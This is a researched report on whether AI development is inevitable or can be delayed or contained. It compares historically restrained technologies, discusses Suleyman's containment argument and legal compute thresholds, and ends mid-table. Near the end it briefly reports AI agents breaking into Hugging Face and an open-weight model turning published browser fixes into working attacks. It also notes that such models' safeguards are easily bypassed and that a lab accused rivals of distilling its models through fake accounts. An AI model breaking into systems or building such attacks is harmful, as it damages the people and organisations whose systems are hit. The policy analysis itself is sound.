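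Barnett and colleagues could answer that valuable inventions attract far more people. If an average of five independent teams would succeed in a given period, the chance that none does is e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent. This is probably closer to the situation in AI, where many well-funded companies pursue the same goal. Removing one team would raise the chance only to 1.8 per cent. But a restriction that affected all the teams, and cut the expected number of successes from 5 to 0.5, would raise it to 61 per cent.

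Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had died young, Héroult would still have made aluminium cheap. But simultaneous discovery is poor evidence about whether bans work, because neither man's government was trying to stop him.

Dafoe gives a better reason to expect AI around a particular time. Researchers knew how to train neural networks long before they had enough computing power to make the method very useful, so the breakthrough couldn't have come much earlier. It was also unlikely to come much later, because computing eventually becomes so cheap that any doctoral student can afford to try the idea. The date therefore depends on the price of computing, which results from investment and policy.

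Drago thinks individual decisions brought AI forward by decades. Google published the design behind today's language models, donors promised a billion dollars to OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff expected little from it. These decisions probably did speed up AI development, but his estimate of decades is doubtful. He bases it on experts' forecasts, which have moved to earlier dates since 2020, and forecasts can also do this when people learn that a technology was closer than they had thought.

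### How much choice competition leaves

Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can restrict some technologies. Nuclear power can be restricted, they say, because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price, whereas nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute. Drago objects that this narrows their thesis and makes it impossible to refute, because any technology that people give up can be said to have lacked a decisive advantage.

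The objection holds only if people judge the advantage after the outcome is known, but they can partly estimate AI's advantage beforehand. A system that could do all human work would be enormously valuable to an owner who could control it. The argument from competition is much weaker for a system that its builder might lose control of, since rivals have no reason to copy a disaster, though they may disagree about how likely the disaster is.

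Whether a technology has a substitute can also depend on earlier choices. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and governments subsidised them until they could. Under Wright's law, a technology's costs fall as people produce more of it, so early support can decide which of two technologies becomes cheap. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could follow the same path and compete with systems that replace workers. Dafoe, however, thinks people often exaggerate how much early choices matter, and that some technologies were more practical from the start.

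Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room to reject Drago's hope. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, whereas a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good reason to expect demand for full automation wherever it works and costs less. But it doesn't show that every society must permit full automation in every occupation. A country that kept human judges or teachers might lose little.

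Social constructivist sociologists and historians have studied how much a technology's form depends on the people involved. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's 1980s work on the bicycle is the classic example. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many women and older riders considered it dangerous. The air-filled tyre was introduced to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until riders using it won races. For years, nobody could have predicted which design would prevail.

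But manufacturers nearly everywhere ended up with much the same low bicycle, which suits Dafoe's view better. He argues that scholars tend to find choice when they study decisions up close and necessity when they study centuries, and that both findings can be right. Large patterns can be real even when close observers miss them. Wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a pond, but the Moon explains the tides, and people could see that it did before anyone knew how. Each pattern still needs its own evidence, however. *Guns and Government: A Comparative Study of Europe and Japan* (2017) adds a reason for caution, suggesting that the determinist account of gunpowder is popular partly because it is simple, while its critics have not agreed on an alternative.

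Other critics emphasise decisive individuals. Drago mentions Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported it as genuine, his superiors might have launched a nuclear attack. His decision is strong evidence that the consequences of a technology can depend on one person, but not that one person could have kept nuclear weapons from existing. Six countries had already tested them by 1983.

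### Whether a long delay counts as control

The premise that bans only delay a technology is hard to test without a time limit. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning seems to be a counterexample, but reply that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage. They may be right, but if thirty years of restraint can't count against the premise, its supporters should say how many years would.

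Keller accepts much of technological determinism but rejects its conclusion. Barnett and colleagues compared humanity to a stream that must reach the valley floor whatever barriers people build. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller replies that much water is not in the ocean, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish, for instance, still live without much of modern technology. But they are a small community inside a country that protects them, so they don't face the military pressure that Japan did.

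The value of a delay depends on its purpose. Delay is a failure for someone who wants a technology never to exist, but a twenty-year delay is a complete success for someone who needs that time to make it safe. People often combine the claim of inevitability with forecasts that AI will arrive around 2030, and those forecasts would be wrong if restrictions delayed it until 2060.

How an inevitable change happens can matter as much as when it happens. Keller draws a comparison with the British Empire, which was bound to lose its colonies. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, but he similarly conceded that people are still its "initiators". They can choose initial conditions that make the result less hostile, although they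 may not know which ones to choose.

Barnett and colleagues also treat timing as a choice. They want people to speed up automation because it could bring medical cures and great wealth sooner. This is a serious consideration, and Keller agrees that delay can lead to deaths, for example if it keeps safer self-driving cars off the roads. But arguing for an earlier date only makes sense if people can affect the date.

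### Whether belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling

The Mechanize essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs at the company. Drago regards talk of inevitability as a recruiting tactic, and argues that people who really believed the outcome was inevitable wouldn't need to work for it. The second point is unfair to Barnett and colleagues. They think someone will automate the economy, not necessarily Mechanize, and they openly hope to speed it up. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but the argument could still be right.

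The belief also affects responsibility. An engineer who thinks that someone else would build the same system next month can feel that taking part changes nothing. Keller replies that people who speed up a technology are not "innocent agents of gravity", because they leave society less time to prepare.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about when companies or governments would hold back if they expected their rivals to. If each becomes convinced that the others will go ahead, all of them will. The belief makes no difference if each would build the technology whatever the others did.

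The atomic bomb is a possible example. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. The warning contributed to the Manhattan Project, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses the episode to argue that warnings can start the race they describe. A mistaken belief about Germany did help produce the bomb, but physicists in several countries already understood the principle by 1939, so the letter may have affected who built it and when more than whether it was built at all.

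There is less evidence about AI. Dotson (2015) lists the belief that technologies are unavoidable as one obstacle to democratic control of them, but nobody seems to have measured how much this belief changes what companies build. The belief can also provoke resistance. Bernie Sanders treats the arrival of AI as settled but considers its consequences a political choice. Technology and Society's article criticises him for describing AI as an outside force that acts on Americans, but he does so to argue for a 32-hour working week and higher taxes on the wealthy.

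## Technologies that were delayed, abandoned or banned

Two research projects have searched for cases in which people gave up a useful technology. Such cases should be rare if competition always forces people to adopt useful technologies. The projects found many candidates, although some look weaker on inspection.

### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, compiled the larger collection, which has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further analysis. He rates how strong the restraint was and how far it might apply to AI, and describes these ratings as subjective.

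*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), which introduces the survey, includes some delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In other cases, people decided not to proceed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's planned bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Only these deliberate cases are evidence that people can hold a technology back on purpose.

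AI Impacts uses a narrower rule in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes projects that people dropped because they were too expensive or too dangerous for their owners. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking others and searching the literature, then answer a standard set of questions about each.

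AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three completed studies, on civil nuclear power, geoengineering and a faster way of testing vaccines. The estimates of value forgone are billions of dollars a year for nuclear power and trillions for the other two. Rick Korzekwa, who drew lessons from the studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, warns that nobody knows who could have captured that value. The gain available to any one company or state may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. This matters because competitive pressure depends on what a company or state can gain for itself, however much the world as a whole would benefit.

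### Nuclear weapons

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk article by the nuclear-policy specialist Carl Robichaud, contrasts these forecasts with today's total of nine nuclear-armed states.

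*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons, so about two-thirds never got the bomb. Maas gives a range of 31 to 38 programmes undertaken or considered. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989.

Robichaud gives four reasons why more states did not build nuclear weapons. Alliances protected many states that had no bomb, export controls made one slower and more expensive to build, and states that tried to build one risked sanctions or air strikes. He thinks the fourth reason, a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, may have mattered most. According to the Hoover Institution, West Germany had to renounce nuclear weapons to join the Western alliance.

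Some of this restraint was involuntary. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, emphasises that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked a route to the bomb by limiting competition between nuclear suppliers. Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads, agreed in 1994 to give them up in return for security assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. HCSS (2025) notes that refusing to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made the new country an international pariah. Giving up the warheads now looks like a serious loss, since Russia has invaded Ukraine, though Ukraine would have needed to do further work before it could use them. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, found that lasting commitments to cooperate were the most effective way to persuade states to give up their programmes, and that coercion was the most likely to backfire.

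These efforts limited the number of nuclear states much more than the size of their arsenals. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 57,000 nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates the world total at 12,187 and reports that all nine nuclear states are modernising their forces. The controls are also under strain. The 2026 conference to review the treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*. Small Wars Journal reports that the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 ended continuous international monitoring there.

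### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in 1969. Germs were unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections.

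The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

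The United States kept to its decision and doesn't seem to have lost anything by it, which is evidence against the view that a state can't safely hold back alone. But the Soviet breach shows that signing a treaty does little to restrain a state when nobody can check whether it complies. The nuclear treaty had inspectors, although they didn't discover secret nuclear work in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War.

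### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Dozens of countries then banned human cloning, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys two decades after Dolly, so cloning a person is probably possible, but it would be dangerous because most attempts in animals fail, often late in pregnancy.

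Scientists held back less completely from heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. Most of the field accepted a norm against it, but the norm did not stop He Jiankui, a determined Chinese researcher with modest resources. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

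People have lost little so far by giving up either technology. Cloning offers most parents nothing they need, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have a healthy child by testing embryos and choosing one without the disease.

### Civil nuclear power

Countries with access to the same reactors made very different choices. France produces about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its last plant by 1990. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, from which Japan has confirmed one radiation death. In the United States, regulations grew stricter and sometimes changed during construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts' study of nuclear power, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023),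 found that the country had begun building almost no new reactors since 1978.

The study's estimate of what Americans gave up assumes that a fifth of their electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, would come from cheaper nuclear plants instead of coal. At $20 less per megawatt-hour, this would save $16 billion a year. Coal also causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the change would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, the direct saving would be close to zero and about 2,000 deaths a year would be prevented. The result therefore depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power replaces and on whether better regulation would have made nuclear power that much cheaper.

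The figures for Germany are firmer because its plants already existed. Each year, closing half of them added $1.6 billion in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 deaths. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

Another explanation for the stall, from Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture*, is that nuclear power never became much cheaper while solar power and batteries did. This may explain why nuclear power has not recovered, but American construction had nearly stopped before solar power was a serious competitor. The two explanations are connected, because under Wright's law a country that stops building reactors also stops learning how to build them cheaply. South Korea kept building, and its construction costs are about a quarter of America's.

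Opposition to nuclear power may not last. Heinberg (2026), a critic of the technology, acknowledges in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End* that far more Americans approve of it now than one or two decades ago. This year's closure of the Strait of Hormuz has also left governments desperate for alternatives to oil.

### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

The geoengineering method that researchers discuss most would cool the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' geoengineering study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain around $10 billion a year.

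Scientists themselves did most of the work of holding back geoengineering. Until 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers have planned two outdoor experiments since 2010, but environmental groups campaigned against them and neither took place. Governments are unwilling to use a method that nobody has tested outdoors. Korzekwa points out that the opposition is circular, because opponents call the experiments unsafe while preventing the research that could show whether they are.

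AI Impacts' estimate assumes that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of warming, which critics dispute. The restraint is also weakening. *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (Chalmin, 2026), written for a group that opposes the technology, reports a massive increase in research funding.

The third study, AI Impacts' *Vaccine Challenge Trials* (2023), examines trials in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease. These trials take about two months, while ordinary final-stage trials often take years. Researchers ran one for COVID-19 only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that using them earlier would have saved two months, and with them $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives in the United States alone. It got these figures by dividing the pandemic's total harm evenly over 25 months. A second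 method, which compares death rates before and after vaccination, gives only 20,000 lives. Both methods assume that manufacturers could have delivered doses two months earlier.

The ethics boards that approve trials had little reason to hurry. A board gets blamed if it permits a study that harms someone, but rarely gets credit for a discovery. Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars more by finishing its vaccine two months sooner, but neither could sell one without regulators' approval.

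### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but living things use only one. Natural proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms, so immune systems might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria.

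The scientists who asked colleagues not to create mirror bacteria judged the foreseeable benefits to be limited, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules by other means, according to Chemistry World. A complete organism was probably at least a decade away, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this early warning with the response to nuclear weapons. Governments first discussed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations in January 1946, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

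The call has won support from scientists and UNESCO's bioethics committee, which recommended a worldwide moratorium. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. However, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that no moratorium took effect at once. Some of the scientists behind the call warn in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough without lasting policy.

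Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some want to prevent even the development of mirror ribosomes, the structures that would assemble mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome could help make drugs, so banning it would give up more benefits than banning only whole bacteria. Nobody can yet build a mirror organism or a bomb-like weapon from this research, so the restraint has not really been tested.

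### Three controls that failed

Barnett and colleagues cite three failed attempts to restrict a technology. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but did not stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, yet people smuggled the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages. Encryption software spread over the internet anyway.

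Some of these restrictions failed more completely than others. Protestantism won few lasting converts in Spain and Italy, where censorship was strict, although printing was only one influence on religion. Britain also used the law to try to keep skilled workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 after memorizing the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machinery. Arkwright had patented it in 1769, so Britain kept its lead for about two decades. Encryption controls achieved the least because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost. American officials spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, and then dropped the case.

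In all three cases, people were already using the technology, and the authorities wanted to control who had it or what they did with it. That is a different task from persuading everyone not to build something. Nuclear non-proliferation efforts also aim to control an existing technology and have been more successful, mainly because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large, specialised plants can produce. Designs are harder to control because people can memorise them.

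### Do substitutes and slow advantages explain the pattern?

According to Barnett and colleagues, people can hold back a technology only if it has a close substitute or its advantage is slow to arrive. The table shows how this rule applies to the cases.

| Technology | Close substitute? | Quick, large advantage? | Result | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Alliances, for some states | Yes | Nine states have them, most others gave up | Partly |
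| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Doubtful | United States stopped, Soviet Union cheated | Partly |
| Human cloning | Yes, for most parents | No | No confirmed births | Yes |
| Heritable gene editing | Usually embryo testing | No | Widely condemned, but done | Mostly |
| Civil nuclear power | Coal and gas | No | Some countries refused it | Yes |
| Geoengineering | No cheap one | No | Not used | Yes |
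| Vaccine challenge trials | Ordinary trials, but slower | Yes | Delayed until too late | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | No | Not built | Too early to tell |
| Printing, machinery, encryption | No | Yes | Controls failed or only delayed | Yes |

Most cases fit the rule, but nuclear weapons fit only if it applies to humanity as a whole. Nobody prevented their development, and the most powerful states all have them. If the rule applies to each state, it fails for most of the countries that considered building a bomb. Barnett and colleagues could reply that an American security guarantee was a substitute, though each special explanation added after the event makes the rule less useful for prediction. This one works for Germany and Japan but less well for Argentina and Brazil, two rivals outside such an arrangement that wound down their nuclear programmes and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's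 facilities. Argentina did so despite having lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982.

The Soviet biological weapons programme poses the opposite problem. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, so by the rule it should have been able to give up biological weapons easily. Its officials built them anyway, and some of them believed that the Americans were cheating too. Having a substitute makes it easier for a country to give up a weapon, but it may still refuse if it suspects that its rivals are keeping theirs.

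Vaccine trials are the clearest exception. The advantage was immediate, and the first company to finish would have earned billions. Companies still held back because the same regulators controlled market access for all of them, so none could profit by acting alone. Competition doesn't force companies to act when one authority can block them all. The example is limited because it involved a delay of months in how companies tested a product that they all went on to sell.

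None of these cases shows every major power giving up a technology that each believed would bring a quick and overwhelming advantage. This supports Barnett and colleagues, but not strongly, because very few technologies meet that description, and the table has only one clear example among weapons.

### Biases in the record

Historians can easily underestimate how often people decide not to pursue a technology, because rejected proposals are less well known than the weapons states built and may survive only in a footnote or a classified file. Maas therefore thinks his survey may undercount such decisions. He adds that later observers tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, even when the people who stopped it were worried about its risks.

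However, that assumption is often right, which creates the opposite bias. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which needed heavy shielding to protect their crews, and Project Excalibur, an American plan for X-ray lasers in space whose test results scientists disputed. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s partly to buyers who considered petrol cars more masculine, but electric cars also had heavy batteries and a short range. The Tokugawa ban on firearms, another of his cases, was never complete. A case should count as restraint only if there is evidence that the technology seemed feasible and useful to those who rejected it. Many of the 160 candidates may not pass that test.

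Secrecy also makes the record of restraint unreliable. In the early 1980s the United States was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was only after Pasechnik defected in 1989. Some apparent examples of restraint today could be programmes that nobody has discovered.

AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had resisted, and Barnett and colleagues picked controls that failed, so their examples can show that attempts to stop a technology sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but not how often. Estimating that would require a list of all the technologies that people seriously tried to stop, including the forgotten ones. The best approximation is Bleek's list of nuclear programmes, because it includes both the states that built a bomb and those that gave up.

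### Which favourable conditions AI has

Maas identifies three features that seem to have helped people hold back without an international agreement: a long development period with uncertain rewards and no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He thinks these features are weaker or absent for AI. The other features in the table come from Robichaud and Korzekwa.

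| Feature that helped | Example | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| No profit before the technology is complete | Mirror bacteria | No, companies sell each new model |
| Control by one institution | Soviet plan for a national computer network | No, many companies and states compete |
| Public aversion | Nuclear power in Germany and Italy | Partly |
| A scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium | Partly, large numbers of advanced chips |
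| Forbidden work that is easy to recognise | Building a reactor | Mostly not |
| Scientists opposed from an early stage | Geoengineering | No, the field is already large |

The most important difference is probably that these technologies, unlike AI, don't earn profits while they are still being developed. Someone who stops research on mirror bacteria gives up a distant and modest benefit, but an AI company that stops gives up income from its next model. Korzekwa also doubts that AI researchers could establish a taboo like the one on geoengineering, because so many people have already built careers in AI.

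Public aversion to AI may be growing. Faster, Please!'s *The axis of US decline* criticises activists who oppose both data centres and the nuclear plants that could power them. Local opposition can stop a single project. Protests stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, California, in the 1960s, and such protests later grew into a national movement. But people may object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without wanting less capable AI.

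Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to enriched uranium, and Robichaud notes that outsiders can locate the large clusters that train leading models. It is harder to tell what the chips are used for. Inspectors can recognise a reactor under construction, but Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a dangerous system may look just like one updating a search engine. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that it is harder to exclude others from AI than from nuclear technology.

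How much restraint is enough also depends on the danger. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many removes about half the risk. Korzekwa thinks a single AI system might be able to threaten the whole world. If so, controls as successful as those on nuclear weapons would be inadequate, since nine states have acquired nuclear weapons anyway.

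## Whether the spread of AI can be contained

Most controls on nuclear weapons came after the first bombs and try to limit who can get one. Several writers hope to do the same with AI. Containment in this sense means a society can limit who has a technology and what they use it for, or shut it down. It doesn't require anyone to stop building better systems.

### Suleyman and Bhaskar's containment problem

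The best-known account of containment is *The Coming Wave* (2023) by Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who became head of Microsoft AI in 2024, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment* paraphrases their definition of containment as a set of linked technical, cultural, legal and political mechanisms that keep a technology under society's control.

Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that technologies spread by default. A useful invention creates demand, producers compete to meet it, the price falls, and more people buy or copy the product. They argue that resistance to the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle failed in the long run, as did attempts by Japanese and Chinese rulers to keep out foreign technology, though Japan's restrictions lasted two centuries. They treat nuclear weapons as a partial exception that depended on high costs, strong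 international efforts and luck.

They expect AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain. Both improve quickly, have many legitimate uses, and could let a small group cause enormous harm. Rivalry between states, the pursuit of profit and scientists' wish to publish also drive them forward.

Containment therefore looks implausible, but Suleyman and Bhaskar consider it necessary because they find both alternatives intolerable. Their publisher, Penguin, describes these as the harms of unchecked openness and the threat of overbearing surveillance. The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second-last "Containment Must Be Possible", according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology (2024). The titles are compatible if the first describes the default and the second a goal, but the need for containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it.

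The book ends with ten steps toward containment. Engineers would do far more safety research and submit their systems to audits. Governments would use choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, to buy time. Critics would help build the technology, companies would adopt purposes besides profit, and states would develop their own expertise and negotiate treaties. The remaining steps are a culture of admitting failures, public movements, and an effort to make all these measures work together. Suleyman thought regulation alone would not be enough. According to Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI*, he dismissed comparisons with cars, planes and medicines as "the classic pessimism-averse answer".

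Reviewers mostly criticised the book's policy proposals. Issues in Science and Technology called them its most problematic part, and a reviewer for Air University, a US Air Force institution, found most of them "grandiose and largely unattainable". Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in their box* suggests that people may be able to contain only the damage from AI, because competition between states makes a global agreement unlikely. If AI will spread anyway, governments should put funding faster software repairs and vaccine production ahead of limiting access.

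Suleyman has since used the word "containment" for confining a single AI system, whereas the book was mainly about a technology spreading through society. In 2023 he didn't expect AI systems that pursue their own goals to be a serious concern for another eight to twelve years. But in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay from November 2025, he asked how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and proposed building systems with limited autonomy for fields such as medicine. In January 2026 he argued that containment has to come before efforts to give AI good goals, because nobody can steer something they can't control. He also announced in the 2025 essay that he would lead a Microsoft team working on superintelligence, so he is now subject to the competitive pressures that the book describes.

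### How AI capabilities spread

Access to an existing capability spreads as it gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the price of matching an earlier model's score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

These are prices per token, and newer models often use many more tokens for each answer. *Cost of pass* accounts for this by measuring the expected cost of a correct answer, which is c/p if one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that this cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold a year on a harder one. The paper itself estimates that the price of a given benchmark score usually falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Even at 3.2-fold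 a year, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $3 in three years.

Toby Ord has argued that running costs will remain a burden, because developers increasingly improve results by letting models reason for longer, and users pay for that reasoning every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability still falls rapidly. A high price therefore delays wide use of a new capability but doesn't prevent it.

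Training also gets cheaper. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval: 5 to 14 months). At that rate, efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year (range: 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). Some other estimates are as high as tenfold. AI chips have also delivered 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

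Developers of open-weight models publish the models' trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change them. People can copy the files at almost no cost, and the developer can't recall them, as was the case with encryption software in the 1990s. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that users can easily bypass the models' safeguards because no one controls access.

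Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, because the defenders had already repaired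 the flaws and only had to deliver the repairs.

Developers can also copy one another's methods. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a rival model, R1, and described its training. Epoch AI put R1's cost at one-thirtieth of o1's. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to the summary in *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, an online bibliography, Anthropic has accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million conversations with its models through over 24,000 fake accounts. If the accusation is correct, keeping weights secret doesn't fully protect a model that the public can use.

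### What happens to a legal threshold

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If training efficiency triples each year, the same capability will take 10²⁶/3³, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, after three years. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the number will be 10²⁶/6³, or about 5 × 10²³.

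| Years from now | Operations, if efficiency triples yearly | Operations, if it rises sixfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

If the original training costs $100 million and chips keep improving at the rate Epoch AI reports, the cost after three years will be about $1.1 million in the first case and $140,000 in the second.

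California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations. If a capability takes about that much computation today, new models with it would fall outside those laws almost at once. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. The capability would drop below that level after about 25 months if training efficiency tripled each year, or about 15 months if it rose sixfold each year. Meanwhile, leading developers increase the computing power they use for training about fivefold each year, so the same threshold covers a growing number of models.

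Something like this may already have happened. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, though it calls the second figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 is therefore probably below the European threshold. Better algorithms may not explain the whole difference in training computation if Moonshot AI also learned from other companies' models.

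Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but they would soon be regulating anyone who could spend a million dollars on training. They also don't know how fast to lower it, since the two rates in the example give results that differ by a factor of eight after three years. A fixed threshold is more useful for identifying the largest new models, whose abilities nobody has tested yet. European law accounts for this weakness by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

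### How far open-weight models lag

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones shows how much time a developer gains by keeping its weights secret. Epoch AI estimates this lag from its Capabilities Index and a separate index of skill at cyberattacks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have also tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI compared those skills with those of older closed models, and CAISI also assessed the model's general ability.

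| Assessment | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
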